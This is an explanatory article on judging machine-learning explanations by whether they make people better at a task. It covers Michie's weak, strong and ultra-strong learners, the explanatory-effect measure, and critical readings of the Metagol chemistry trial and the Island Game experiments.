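# Judging machine explanations by whether they make humans better at the task

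## The standard and how it is measured

Machine learning programs improve at a task by finding patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many predict well but give their users no idea how. Research on interpretability (or explainable AI) tries to explain how these programs work, and an explanation may be a rule, a highlighted picture or a paragraph of reasons. The field has never agreed on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that most evaluation rested on "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers would declare a class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and then compete to build the best model within that class.

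An explanation's apparent clarity is weak evidence that it helps people do the task. A tidy diagram can leave its reader unable to say what the system would do with the next case, and a user who reports being satisfied may only have enjoyed reading something fluent. Automatic scoring does not obviously help either, since *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports a systematic gap between language-model quality metrics and what people learned. An older proposal, which is harder to satisfy by accident, is to give the explanation to one group and not to another, then compare how well both groups do the same task.

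### Michie's three criteria

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a version of this standard in 1988, when he classified learning systems as weak, strong or ultra-strong. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) describes the three categories. A weak learner only has to get better at its task as it receives data. It may predict very accurately, but it does not have to communicate what it has learned. A strong learner must also express what it has learned in a form that people can understand, which Michie took to mean symbols, such as logical rules. An ultra-strong learner must also teach a person what it has learned, so that the person's own performance improves.

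*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) measures improvement against a user who studies only the training data. Someone who looks through a hundred labelled examples will usually learn something without a machine, so the machine's explanation has to help more than studying the examples alone.

The criteria grew out of the "human window", an idea Michie published in 1982. It holds that the brain can store and compute only so much, so people cannot understand a message that demands more, even if it is correct. The evidence came from chess.

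### Chess endgames that experts could not follow

When only a few chess pieces are left, a computer can work out the right result for every possible position. In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a program that did this for king and queen against king and rook, and stored all the moves in a large look-up table. International Masters played against it with the queen, the side that should win, but failed to win after many attempts. The program kept defending in ways they found bizarre, such as separating its king from its rook. When they wanted to know the strategy, the only answer they got from the program or Thompson was "It's in the table."

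Michie told this story in the book *The Creative Computer*. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera (2022) reprint it, along with its sequel, in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*. In the sequel, two supervisors are watching an automated system in a factory or a defence post when it does the equivalent of separating king and rook, and they have no way to find out whether it is broken. Michie did not object to every black box. He even thought that an opaque but accurate model might do science some good, since scientists would have to find new explanations for its unexpected predictions.

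A look-up table contains no explanation of its answers. Programs that did produce symbolic output were more awkward for Michie. One was ID3, by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan, which could build a decision tree from examples. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a conclusion. ID3 built one for a chess endgame from the complete set of positions. The tree was correct and efficient, but human chess experts could not understand it. In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, Gaines quotes Michie's 1986 verdict, "just a total blackout".

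Michie described a similar case in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*. White has a pawn one step from becoming a queen, Black has a rook, and there are 209,718 legal positions with White to move. A tree of 83 nodes sorted the won positions from the rest, and Michie called it "an end-game theory for Martians". Alen Shapiro, whose doctoral thesis criticised earlier computer-made rules as "opaque to the user", built a replacement with the help of chess experts. They broke the problem into named sub-problems, such as whether Black has a simple way to delay the new queen, and the computer learned a small tree for each. Gaines counts nine trees with 122 nodes in total, so the replacement was larger than the original, and any improvement came from its structure.

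Michie and Gaines give different accounts of the new system, and neither had a test score to settle the matter. Michie reports that endgame specialists who questioned it were impressed and felt that its grasp of this small domain exceeded their own. Gaines thought the nine trees were "fairly difficult to understand" even separately, and incomprehensible once combined.

Michie wanted machines to teach experts as well as produce readable output. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988), a project report for the US Army Research Institute, lists among its aims machine methods for teaching concepts to human experts in domains that no human had mastered. One such domain was the chess ending of king and two bishops against king and queen. The researchers sent thirteen grandmasters a winning line of the greatest possible length and asked them to divide it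 into phases. Three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be used publicly. The report also warns that automating air-traffic control or nuclear accident warning is dangerous without rules that both computers and people can interpret.

### Logical rules and highlighted pixels

The learners closest to what Michie had in mind belong to inductive logic programming (ILP). An ILP system receives positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge. It searches for logical rules that, when added to the background knowledge, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Suppose the background knowledge lists who is a parent of whom, and the examples are pairs of people, some of them grandparent and grandchild. The system can return the rule that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. "Parent of" and "grandparent of" are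 predicates, the named properties and relations that make up such rules.

Rules learned from real data are harder to understand. Michie prints one that an ILP system learned from biological test results on 55 drugs. It ranks drug A above drug B if A has a chemical group of a certain polarity and size at position 3 and another at position 4, and B has none at position 5. The system found 59 rules, from which people put together seven by hand. These seven were about 85% accurate on held-out data, compared with about 67% for learning programs working alone. A chemist can read them, but the ultra-strong criterion also requires that a chemist who has read them choose better compounds than one who has only studied the test results.

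Neural networks, which dominate machine learning today, store what they learn as very large collections of numbers rather than as rules. A common substitute for rules is the saliency explanation, which highlights the words, pixels or features that most influenced one particular output. To compute it, a program may cover parts of an image one at a time and record how much the output changes, or calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. On an X-ray the result is usually a coloured patch, and the doctor has to work out what about that place mattered. In *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) similarly question whether the box that a Google service draws around a face counts as an explanation if the user never learns how the system derived it. A saliency map may also be unfaithful,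 meaning that it misdescribes what the network computed, and even a faithful map may not help anyone.

A strict reading of Michie's scheme excludes such maps because they are not symbolic and so do not reach the strong level. But comparing people who have the explanation with people who don't works just as well for these maps.

### The explanatory effect

Michie proposed no measure for any of this, and three decades passed before anyone reported a trial that met the ultra-strong criterion. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, reduced the comparison to a subtraction:

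E = C(explained) − C(unaided)

Ai and colleagues define comprehension, C, as a group's mean accuracy in classifying cases outside the training material. C(explained) is the accuracy of people who have briefly studied an explanation of what the machine learned from a set of examples. C(unaided) is the accuracy of a comparable self-learning group, which had only the examples. The explanatory effect, E, is C(explained) minus C(unaided). They call an explanation beneficial if E is above zero and harmful if E is below it. Their definitions cover only symbolic learners, but they note that more general definitions could include explanations of neural networks.

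In a hypothetical test, three groups of four people are each scored on 20 new questions. One group studied only the examples, another also had a short explanation, and the third also had a long one.

| Group | Scores out of 20 | Mean accuracy | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 12, 10, 13, 9 | 55% | |
| With short explanation | 16, 14, 17, 13 | 75% | +20 points |
| With long explanation | 9, 11, 8, 8 | 45% | −10 points |

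The long explanation did harm, even though every line of it may have been true. The formula doesn't include whether an explanation is true or how much people liked it. People have limited time and memory, so an explanation that uses them up leaves less for the examples, from which people might have learned more.

Groups of four are of course far too small. A real trial has to assign people at random and then check that chance alone would rarely produce a gap of the size observed. A result near zero also needs care, because it can mean that nobody understood the explanation or that everybody knew its content beforehand. Baskar and colleagues accordingly treat better performance as sufficient evidence that an explanation was intelligible, and do not treat it as necessary. (They would also accept a reader who correctly refutes the explanation.)

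### Four choices in every test

The formula leaves a lot open, and two competent teams can fill it in differently and get opposite signs from the same explanation.

People's answers can be scored against the facts, such as whether a borrower repaid or a patient has a disease, or against the model's output, whether or not it is correct. How well people do on the second measure is called simulatability. If an AI predicts loan defaults correctly in eight cases out of ten, a participant who has learned to reproduce its answers perfectly scores ten out of ten against the model and eight out of ten against the facts. In a solved chess endgame the two scores are the same, because the machine's answers are all correct. Elsewhere the choice depends on the purpose. An auditor looking for faults needs to predict the model, while a doctor needs to know whether the patient has the disease. Michie's criterion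 concerns performance of the task itself, which normally means scoring against the facts.

The measured benefit of an explanation also depends heavily on the comparison group. Michie's self-learners see the same examples as the explained group, so the explanation is the only difference between them. In studies of people who make decisions with AI help, the explanation's effect is often harder to isolate, because the AI gives both a recommendation and the reasons for it. Suppose people alone get 60% of cases right, people who see only the AI's recommendation get 75%, and people who see the recommendation with an explanation get 74%. The recommendation and explanation together raise accuracy by 14 points over no help, but adding the explanation lowers it by one point compared with the recommendation alone. To measure what the explanation contributes, researchers have to use the group that saw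 only the recommendation as the baseline.

The comparison should also include the AI's score when it works alone. If the AI gets 80% alone and people using it get 74%, their involvement lowers the score. Designers of such systems usually hope for complementary performance, where person and AI together beat either one alone. One common obstacle is over-reliance, which means following the AI's recommendation when it is wrong, and a persuasive explanation can make that worse.

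A test can leave the explanation on the screen or remove it first. The comparison with teaching suggests removing it, so that the score on new cases reflects what the person has retained. If the explanation stays in view, the score reflects its value as a tool, and a participant may do well by reading off each answer without learning anything. That could be acceptable for a radiologist whose software is always running. A gain in one kind of test does not guarantee a gain in the other. Accounts of Michie's criterion differ on which kind it calls for. Baskar and colleagues refer to the human's performance, while *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* refers to the "joint performance", which sounds more like a person with the system still at hand.

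Finally, the result depends on who takes part. Baskar and colleagues point out that intelligibility is a relation between a sender, a message and a receiver, so an explanation's effect is always an effect on a particular group. The drug rule above might help a chemist but confuse people without that training. Lay participants are cheaper and easier to find than specialists, which makes it easier to recruit a sample large enough to detect a small effect. But Doshi-Velez and Kim expect experts to group information into larger units than lay people do, and suggest they may prefer a bigger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one. Prior skill also matters, because people who already do the task almost perfectly have little room to improve, and any explanation will look useless when tested on them.

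### Tests with people and tests without

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of interpretability by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task or part of it. For example, an explanation for doctors is good if it helps them diagnose patients better. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that such studies also measure how much an explanation written by a human helps, as a baseline. Human-grounded evaluation also tests people, but on a simplified task that lay participants can do. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher scores a formal proxy for clarity, such as the number of features a model uses, which does not by itself show that people find the model clear. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this method most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question.

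Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires human participants, so functionally-grounded work cannot meet it. Application-grounded work can, provided there is a comparison group without the explanation. Some human-grounded work can also measure an explanatory effect. In forward simulation, participants receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they say what change to the input would produce a different output. Both tasks have right and wrong answers, so an explanatory effect can be calculated, although it concerns how well people predict the model. Other human-grounded studies ask participants which of two explanations is of higher quality. These judgments cannot be used to calculate an explanatory effect because participants have not performed a task.

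## Rules for an invented chemistry: the first trial to meet the standard

Michie's ultra-strong criterion went untested for so long partly because nobody had a way to measure whether a person had understood a rule. Predictive accuracy was easy to measure, and by the 1990s many researchers defined machine learning by accuracy alone. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) introduced a measure of understanding and used it to test an inductive logic programming system on students.

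### A reading test for logic programs

Muggleton and colleagues took the idea from school reading comprehension tests. A child reads a short text and answers questions about it, some of which require inference. In one example, a passage says that people long ranked chimpanzees as the cleverest animals after humans, but that dolphins may be cleverer, and the child is asked which animals may be the cleverest. The share of correct answers measures how well the child understood the text. Muggleton and colleagues used the same method, but replaced the text with a logic program, which is a set of logical rules.

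The researchers define a program's comprehensibility to a given population as the mean accuracy with which its members can use the program to classify new cases "after brief study and without further sight". The new cases must be drawn at random from the program's domain. The definition sets no limit on "brief", so the researchers record how long people spend reading.

Two further definitions, of unaided and machine-aided comprehension, turn this into a test of Michie's criterion. Ai and colleagues later built the explanatory effect from the same two quantities. Neither definition includes the words "without further sight", which affects what the trial can show about learning.

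### Inventing a word for "parent"

The test material came from family trees, a standard example for teaching Prolog, a programming language made of logical rules. In Prolog, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The rule `p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y)` means p holds between X and Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is the father of Y.

A learner whose background knowledge contains only "father" and "mother" needs four such rules to define "grandparent", one for each combination of the two, and eight to define "great-grandparent". The definitions become shorter if the learner can create the missing concept of a parent. Adding a predicate that the background knowledge does not contain is called predicate invention. The learner might call the new predicate p1 and define it with two rules, one for fathers and one for mothers. Then "grandparent" takes a single rule, `p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z),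 p1(Z,Y)`. The learner cannot supply the usual name, "parent", so a human reader has to work out what p1 means.

Metagol, the system that Muggleton and colleagues chose for their trial, can invent predicates in this way. It takes examples, background knowledge and rule templates called meta-rules. A template might state that P holds between X and Y if Q holds between X and Z and R holds between Z and Y, without specifying P, Q or R. Metagol searches for predicates to fill these slots so that the resulting rules fit the examples. It can also fill a slot with an invented predicate and learn rules for it.

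Muggleton and colleagues measure a program's textual complexity by counting its predicate symbols, function symbols and variables. By that count, inventing "parent" shortens "great-grandparent" from 96 symbols to 24 and "grandparent" from 36 to 21. It lengthens "grandfather" from 18 to 21, because defining p1 adds more symbols than using it removes.

### Family relations under code names

The first experiment tested whether the shorter programs were easier to understand. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues published it a year before the chemistry trial, in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* They began with a pilot at Imperial College London, where 16 computer science students with a strong Prolog background took the test on paper. Thirteen answered every question correctly, so the pilot could show little difference between versions of a program. About a third of the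 students made notes on their sheets, and some had written in a meaningful name for p or p1 before starting the questions, without being asked.

The main experiment took place in April 2016 with 87 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, who had taken at least one course in Prolog. Three did not finish. The researchers also excluded six who had answered "don't know" to more than half the questions, leaving 78. (Those six may well have been the people who found the programs least comprehensible, so the remaining scores are probably a little flattering.)

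Each student worked through four relations in the same order: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The program always called the relation p. Some students saw "father", "mother" and ordinary first names, while others saw q1, q2 and two-letter codes. Every student had the invented predicate in two of the four problems. Each problem had seven questions, five about whether p held between two particular people and two about who could fill a gap. Students also had to say in their own words what p meant, either before or after answering the questions.

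Students who gave p its correct meaning also answered more questions correctly.

| Relation | Correct name: students | Mean score out of 7 | Wrong name: students | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

The differences are large and statistically clear, but they do not establish that recognising a concept helps people use it. Muggleton and colleagues concede that being able to work through the rules may instead make them easier to name. As a partial check, some students had to name p before answering the questions. They should have done better if thinking about the meaning helps, but in general they did not. "Ancestor" was the hardest relation, which may be because its definition refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent or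 a parent of an ancestor) or because it came last, when students may have been tired.

The invented predicate did little. It seemed to help with "great-grandparent", where it shortens the text most, but only among students who saw code names and answered the questions before naming anything. Their advantage was about 1.6 questions out of seven, with p = 0.09. If the invented predicate made no difference, a gap at least that large would still turn up about 9% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. The authors also looked at several relations and conditions, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. They call their hypothesis "partially" confirmed, which overstates the evidence.

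As printed in both papers, the version of the "grandfather" program with the invented predicate requires X to be a parent of Y's father. That includes a father's mother and leaves out a mother's father, so it does not define "grandfather". If students saw the program in that form, comparing the two versions on this problem makes little sense, and the mismatch might help explain why only 28 of the 78 gave the expected name.

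All 78 students had the rules in front of them, so the experiment compared different ways of writing an explanation. It could not measure the effect of having an explanation, because no group worked without the rules.

### The same rules as a chemistry problem

A self-learning group would have guessed "grandparent" too easily from a family tree, so for the second experiment Muggleton and colleagues kept the tree but presented it as chemistry. In the sheet reproduced in the paper's preprint, the reader works in a chemical laboratory and has tested substances called aa, ab and so on for two reactions, q1 and q2. The sheet lists 21 observed reactions in which one substance turns into another, and test results for ten pairs of substances. Five pairs are "exothermic" (linked by reactions that release energy) and five are not. The reader has to work out what makes a pair exothermic.

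Metagol's answer was the four rules for "grandparent", with q1 in place of "father" and q2 in place of "mother".

| Family meaning | Chemistry version |
|---|---|
| X is the father of Y's father | `exothermic(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q1(Z,Y)` |
| X is the father of Y's mother | `exothermic(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q2(Z,Y)` |
| X is the mother of Y's mother | `exothermic(X,Y) :- q2(X,Z), q2(Z,Y)` |
| X is the mother of Y's father | `exothermic(X,Y) :- q2(X,Z), q1(Z,Y)` |

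A pair is exothermic if two reactions in a row lead from the first substance to the second, whichever reactions they are. The list shows that ac turns into ag by q2 and ag turns into an by q1, so the pair ac and an is exothermic. Knowing real chemistry does not help. The five negative results are well chosen. Translated back into the family, they are a married couple, two pairs of parent and child, a great-grandfather with his great-grandchild, and a grandchild and grandmother in the wrong order. The five positive results include at least one example for each of the four rules.

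None of the four rules uses an invented predicate. Metagol can invent one, p1, but the students received the longer version of the explanation, without it.

In December 2016, 43 cognitive science undergraduates at Osnabrück took part during a lecture. They knew Prolog and logic well but had not studied inductive logic programming. The researchers randomly assigned 22 to look for the rules themselves. These students saw the reactions and test results, tried to write down what made a pair exothermic, and answered seven questions like those in the family experiment. They then saw Metagol's rules and took a second test of the same kind. The other 21 did an unrelated task of similar length and effort, saw the rules, and took the test once.

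Only one of the 22 students found the correct rules. Nine wrote no rule, and the other twelve got it wrong. One student wrote only the last of the four rules in the table, which covers two of the five positive results and, in family terms, corresponds to the paternal grandmother. Another defined what was not exothermic and counted everything else as exothermic, which was too broad.

Muggleton and colleagues left the successful student out of the score comparison. This student had full marks on both tests.

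| Group | Mean score from examples (out of 7) | Mean score with Metagol's rules (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for the rules first (21 students) | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Received the rules at once (21 students) | not tested | 4.33 |

### How much the rules added

The paper's main result is that the first group improved by 3.48 questions, or 50 percentage points (p < 0.001). However, this compares the same people's scores on two tests. By the second test, they had already answered one set of questions and spent time puzzling over the reactions, so some of the improvement could be due to practice.

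Comparing the two groups rules out practice as an explanation, because both were taking the test for the first time when the first group averaged 1.76 unaided and the second averaged 4.33. The difference is 2.57 questions, or 37 points. This comparison is also closer to Michie's criterion and to the later definition of the explanatory effect, since both compare different people. However, the researchers removed the student in the first group who solved the problem unaided, while anyone in the second group who could have done so stayed in. Putting that student back raises the first group's unaided mean to about 2.0 and lowers the effect to 33 points. A rough t-test from the published means and standard deviations gives p of about 0.002, so chance is still an unlikely explanation.

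With the rules, students who had tried the problem first scored 5.24 and the other group scored 4.33, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.119). Muggleton and colleagues had predicted no difference and count this as support. But with 21 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of more than two questions for those who had tried the problem first. Practice might explain such an advantage, or the failed search might have prepared students to understand the rules. The trial could not measure the effect of practice alone because it had no group that took the test twice without seeing the rules.

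The unaided score of 1.76 is oddly low. In the family version, which the chemistry questions copied, five questions offered "true", "false" and "don't know", and two offered four possible answers and "don't know". Someone who guessed on every question would average 3.0. There are two likely reasons the students did worse. Many may have chosen "don't know", which earned nothing. Others may have had a rule that was too narrow and rejected pairs they should have accepted, because the answer to four of the five true-or-false questions in the family version is "true". Both groups faced the same choices, so comparing them is still fair. But some of the gap may reflect how willing people were to commit to an answer, and the gap would probably have been smaller if the test had required an answer every time.

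### Using a rule and remembering it

The phrase "without further sight" requires removing the explanation before the test, but the experiments do not seem to have met this requirement. In the family experiment, students first saw the facts, tree and rules on a separate page, then saw them again beside the first question or the request for a name. Muggleton and colleagues do not report removing the rules in the chemistry experiment, and they describe the way the second group received them as "analogous to the first experiment". Students could therefore probably look at the rules for at least part of the test.

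If so, the scores show how well students could apply the rules, but not whether they had learned them. A student who noticed that the four rules amount to "any two steps" could easily have remembered that for a week, while one who checked each pair against the four lines may have retained nothing. The scores cannot distinguish these students. In the family experiment, students who misnamed "grandparent" averaged 5.04 and those who recognised the relation averaged 6.56. The chemistry students' averages of 5.24 and 4.33 are close to the first figure and well below the second. This suggests, though only weakly because the two experiments involved different people, that the chemistry students were working through rules rather than grasping an idea. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, the 2025 paper with almost the same title and some of the same researchers, tightened the requirement. It defines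 the explanatory effect with two separate random groups and applies "without further sight" to both.

The test cases were also not very new. If the chemistry questions were as similar to the family questions as the paper indicates, they covered other pairs within the same network of 17 substances, so students did not have to apply the rules to a new set of reactions.

### Hard to find, easy to use

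Muggleton and colleagues conclude that people find some relational concepts hard to learn from examples but easy to understand once someone states them. They call the result a "world first demonstration" of ultra-strong machine learning, but add that it can hold only when the machine has learned something correct. In the preprint, they make a larger claim, that black boxes are acceptable for building intelligent individuals but not for societies that include people. They imagine training a snail's neural network to play expert Go, and point out that the snail could never explain to other snails how to play well.

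The evidence supports a limited version of the first half of their conclusion. One success in 22 shows that the rules were hard to find in a short classroom exercise (the whole experiment took about 20 minutes) with unfamiliar codes and a cover story that gave no clue. It does not show that the concept itself is hard, since every student already knew what a grandparent was. In the lecture slides *Comprehensibility*, Muggleton (2024) summarises the result as machines teaching humans "unfamiliar concepts", which claims more than the trial showed. "Easy to use" is also relative, since students with the rules still missed between a quarter and two fifths of the questions.

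The trial also doesn't isolate what the machine contributed to the explanation. A lecturer could have written the same four rules, and students would presumably have benefited just as much. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a comparison with human explanations, which would have been easy to add here, for instance by giving a third group the sentence about two reactions in a row. A score near seven in that group would have shown how much of the possible benefit was lost because of Metagol's notation.

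The Prolog notation is also the main reason to be cautious about applying the result to other audiences. The students could read Prolog, but someone who couldn't would have got little from four lines of it. Schmid and colleagues had already seen results change with expertise. The Imperial students did well with every version of the programs, while the less experienced Osnabrück students benefited from familiar names. The team expected complete beginners might show stronger or different effects. When the chemistry trial appeared in 2018, they were already running an experiment on people with no background in logic or programming, with the Prolog problems translated into ordinary language.

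## The Island Game: one set of explanations that helped and harmed

In the same paper that defined the explanatory effect, Ai and colleagues used a machine's rules to help teach people to win a small board game. They put the rules into English and illustrated them with pictures of the board, so participants needed no Prolog. The final test scores show what participants had retained, because they no longer had the explanations in front of them. The explanations improved play in some positions and apparently worsened it in others. Ai and colleagues knew of no earlier work on whether a machine's explanations could worsen people's understanding of a task.

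### Why noughts and crosses needed a disguise

The underlying game was noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), and the first three trials used it openly. The participants were undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Ai and colleagues found no consistent effect in any of these groups. Most participants played reasonably well from the start. The researchers think that the adults knew the game too well to learn much more, and that the pupils had limited attention and too much information to take in.

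The researchers invented the Island Game. The board has three islands with three territories each, and every territory has one or more resources, such as water or fish. Two players take turns occupying territories. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. Noughts and crosses has eight winning lines. In the Island Game, three of these lines become islands and the other five become resources, so every position in one game has a counterpart in the other, and the same moves win.

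Someone who spots the match can use everything they know about noughts and crosses. Ai and colleagues expected few people to spot it, because psychologists had found that people notice an analogy mostly when two problems look alike. The disguise also makes the game harder to play. Two crosses in a row stand out on a grid, but in the Island Game a player has to search for the third territory with fish.

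### Counting pairs instead of looking ahead

The explanations came from MIPlain, an ILP system that adapts an earlier game learner called MIGO. Both descend from Metagol, which produced the rules in the chemistry trial. MIGO learns by playing against an opponent that never makes a mistake. At the start, MIGO can only generate legal moves and recognise a won or drawn game. MIPlain also learns from moves that fail to win, and it favours rules that take fewer steps to run.

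Its most important addition is a predicate for the number of pairs a player has. A pair is two marks by the same player on a line whose third square is empty, so it is a threat to win on the next turn. With this predicate MIPlain learned three rules for X, who always moves first. On an ordinary grid they amount to the following:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none.
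- To win in three moves, make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair, such that once your opponent blocks it you have a two-move win.

Here is a three-move win played out, with X to move in the position on the left.

```
start       X plays     O blocks    X plays
            centre                  top right

X . .       X . .       X . .       X . X
. . O       . X O       . X O       . X O
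. . .       . . .       . . O       . . O
```

X takes the centre and gets one pair, on the diagonal, which O has to block at the bottom right. That gives O a pair in the right-hand column. X then takes the top right square, which blocks O's pair and creates two for X, along the top row and the other diagonal. O can stop only one of them. The condition that the opponent has no pair is essential. If X had taken the bottom left square instead, X would also have had two pairs, but O would have won immediately by taking the top right.

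In Prolog, MIPlain's two-move rule takes two clauses. One requires a move that leads to a suitable board, and the other defines a suitable board by the number of pairs each player has. The predicate for a suitable board, which MIPlain labels `win_2_1`, is invented, like p1 in the family trees. MIGO cannot count pairs, so it has to define a two-move win by looking ahead. Its rule requires a move after which the opponent can neither win at once nor stop X from winning on the next turn.

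Counting pairs takes much less effort than following MIGO's rule. In sample positions from slides by Ai and colleagues, two-move wins begin with two marks each on the board, which leaves four free squares after X's next move. To check one candidate move with MIGO's rule, a player has to consider four replies and up to three further moves after each, or up to 12 continuations. A player who counts pairs only has to look at one board. Three-move wins begin with one mark each, and checking one candidate by brute force can mean following 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 continuations. With the pair rule, the opponent's reply is forced, and the player only has to look for a two-move win after it.

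### Fifteen positions before and fifteen after

In the main trial, participants learned the rules of the Island Game and played one practice game against a computer that moved at random. They then took a test of 15 positions, five for each kind of win, and picked the move they thought was best in each. In each of the nine training positions that followed, they chose between two highlighted moves and then found out which was correct. They then took a second test, which used rotated or mirrored versions of the first 15 positions.

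Both groups learned what a pair was and received the correct answers during training. The explained group also saw comments from MIPlain beside pictures of how the game would continue. In one example, according to the comments, the correct move gives the player one pair, on Island 3. The opponent then blocks it, and the player's next move makes two pairs, Water and Fish, while the opponent has none. The comment beside the wrong move is "Not enough pair(s)". The researchers adjusted the translation from Prolog by hand, so the wording is partly their own.

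Unlike the chemistry trial, this one includes a self-learning group that takes both tests, so researchers can separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of practice. The comparison is also quite demanding, because the self-learners already know about pairs, the most useful concept in MIPlain's rules, and lack only an explanation of how many pairs to aim for and when. However, the trial cannot show which part of the explanation mattered, because participants received the text, the pictures and the contrast with the wrong move together.

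### Better in two moves, worse in three

Ninety crowdworkers aged from 18 to over 65 took part. For the main analysis, Ai and colleagues kept 58 people whose scores before training were within one standard deviation of the mean for every kind of position. They aimed to exclude people who already played well and outliers such as those struggling with the interface. Of these 58, 29 were in the self-learning group and 29 in the explained group.

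On one-move wins, the explained group did no better after training than the self-learning group. On two-move wins, the groups scored similarly before training, but the explained group scored higher afterwards (p = 0.028). This p-value is for the difference between the two groups after training, as the explanatory effect requires.

The p-value for harm appears to come from a different comparison, between the explained group's scores before and after training. On three-move wins, where the groups again started level, Ai and colleagues write that the explained group's performance "reduced after receiving explanations" (p = 0.005). Sessions can last an hour, so people in either group may play worse near the end because they are tired or bored. Attributing the fall to the explanations requires showing that the explained group ended up below the self-learning group. Ai, Langer and colleagues make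 this explicit in a sequel, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), where they recommend testing the difference between the two groups' means and do not classify an explanation as harmful or beneficial unless that difference is significant.

The original paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the overly complex explanations led to "significantly worse performance than unaided human learning". That may well be true, since the groups started at the same level and the performance of one of them fell. But the results section gives no separate p-value for this comparison. Its text also gives no average scores, and the size of both effects is shown only in a chart.

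The evidence for a benefit is the gain on two-move wins, which would not survive a common correction for multiple tests. Ai and colleagues tested three kinds of position, so there were three opportunities for a significant result to arise by chance. The correction would require a p-value below about 0.017, which the fall on three-move wins would meet.

Choosing participants by their initial scores adds some doubt. It should not have favoured either group, because the scores predate the training. But it removed 32 of the 90 people, and a slightly different cut-off could have moved a p-value of 0.028 above 0.05. The results also apply only to people who start with middling scores, and beginners with very low scores might respond differently.

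Even with these doubts, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that readable rules always help people. The same learner produced all the explanations, in the same format, for the same participants in a single session. If the results hold up, whether an explanation helps depends on the rule as well as the reader.

### How many rules a person can search

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window". In the slides, they trace the idea to Michie's human window, which they summarise as "a balance between memory and computational complexity". In their version, an explanation does harm if learning it means searching through too many possible rules, and it cannot help if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly.

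The limit on learning rests on an assumption about people. Ai and colleagues assume that a person learns a rule much as Metagol does, by building candidates from templates and familiar predicates and searching through them, and that a person can search only so many. They write the limit as:

B = m^n × p^((1+j)n)

Here m is the number of templates, p is the number of predicates available to fill them, j is the largest number of conditions in a clause, and n is the largest number of clauses that everyone in the group can comprehend. Only n describes the people, while the others describe the language in which the rules are written.

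The formula comes from work on machine learners. *Learning higher-order logic programs* (2019) uses it as an upper limit on the number of programs such a learner can express, and *Logical reduction of metarules* (2019) gives the reasoning. A template has at most j + 1 slots, one for the conclusion and up to j for conditions. Each slot can hold any of the p predicates, so there are at most p^(j+1) ways to fill one template. With m templates, there are at most m × p^(j+1) possible clauses. Each of a program's n clauses can be any of these, so the number of programs is at most (m × p^(j+1))^n, which is B.

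For the Island Game, Ai and colleagues count four templates, two predicates (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions per clause. They estimate that the students in their study could handle four clauses. This gives:

B = 4^4 × 2^12 = 256 × 4,096 = 1,048,576

Each additional clause multiplies the number of possible programs by 32. The researchers count seven clauses in the three-move rule, which matches its own five plus the two it reuses from the rule for a two-move win. There are up to 32^7, or about 34 billion, programs of that length. This is far above the limit, so the window predicts harm.

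The large numbers make the test look more precise than it is. The values of m, p and j are the same on both sides, so comparing 34 billion with one million amounts to comparing seven clauses with four. The count of predicates is also debatable, because it omits the one for recognising a won game, which MIPlain also had. Including it would raise the multiplier for each clause from 32 to 108 without changing the prediction.

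### How much work a rule takes to apply

For the other limit, Ai and colleagues measure mental work. They imagine a person applying a rule the way a computer runs a Prolog program, and count the symbols that pass through memory on the way to an answer. An unknown counts as one, and so does each digit or character. A predicate counts as one plus the total for everything inside its brackets. A noughts and crosses board therefore counts as ten, one for the predicate that marks it as a board and nine for the squares.

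Their worked example uses this position, with X to move:

```
X X O
. X .
O . O
```

The task is to find a legal move. In the answer given, X takes the bottom middle square, which happens to complete a column and win the game.

| Step | Symbols | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a move from this board to an unknown one | 1 for "move", 10 for the board, 1 for the unknown | 12 |
| Find a move to a particular new board | 1 for "move", 10 for the old board, 10 for the new one | 21 |
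| Register that the search succeeded | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 34 |

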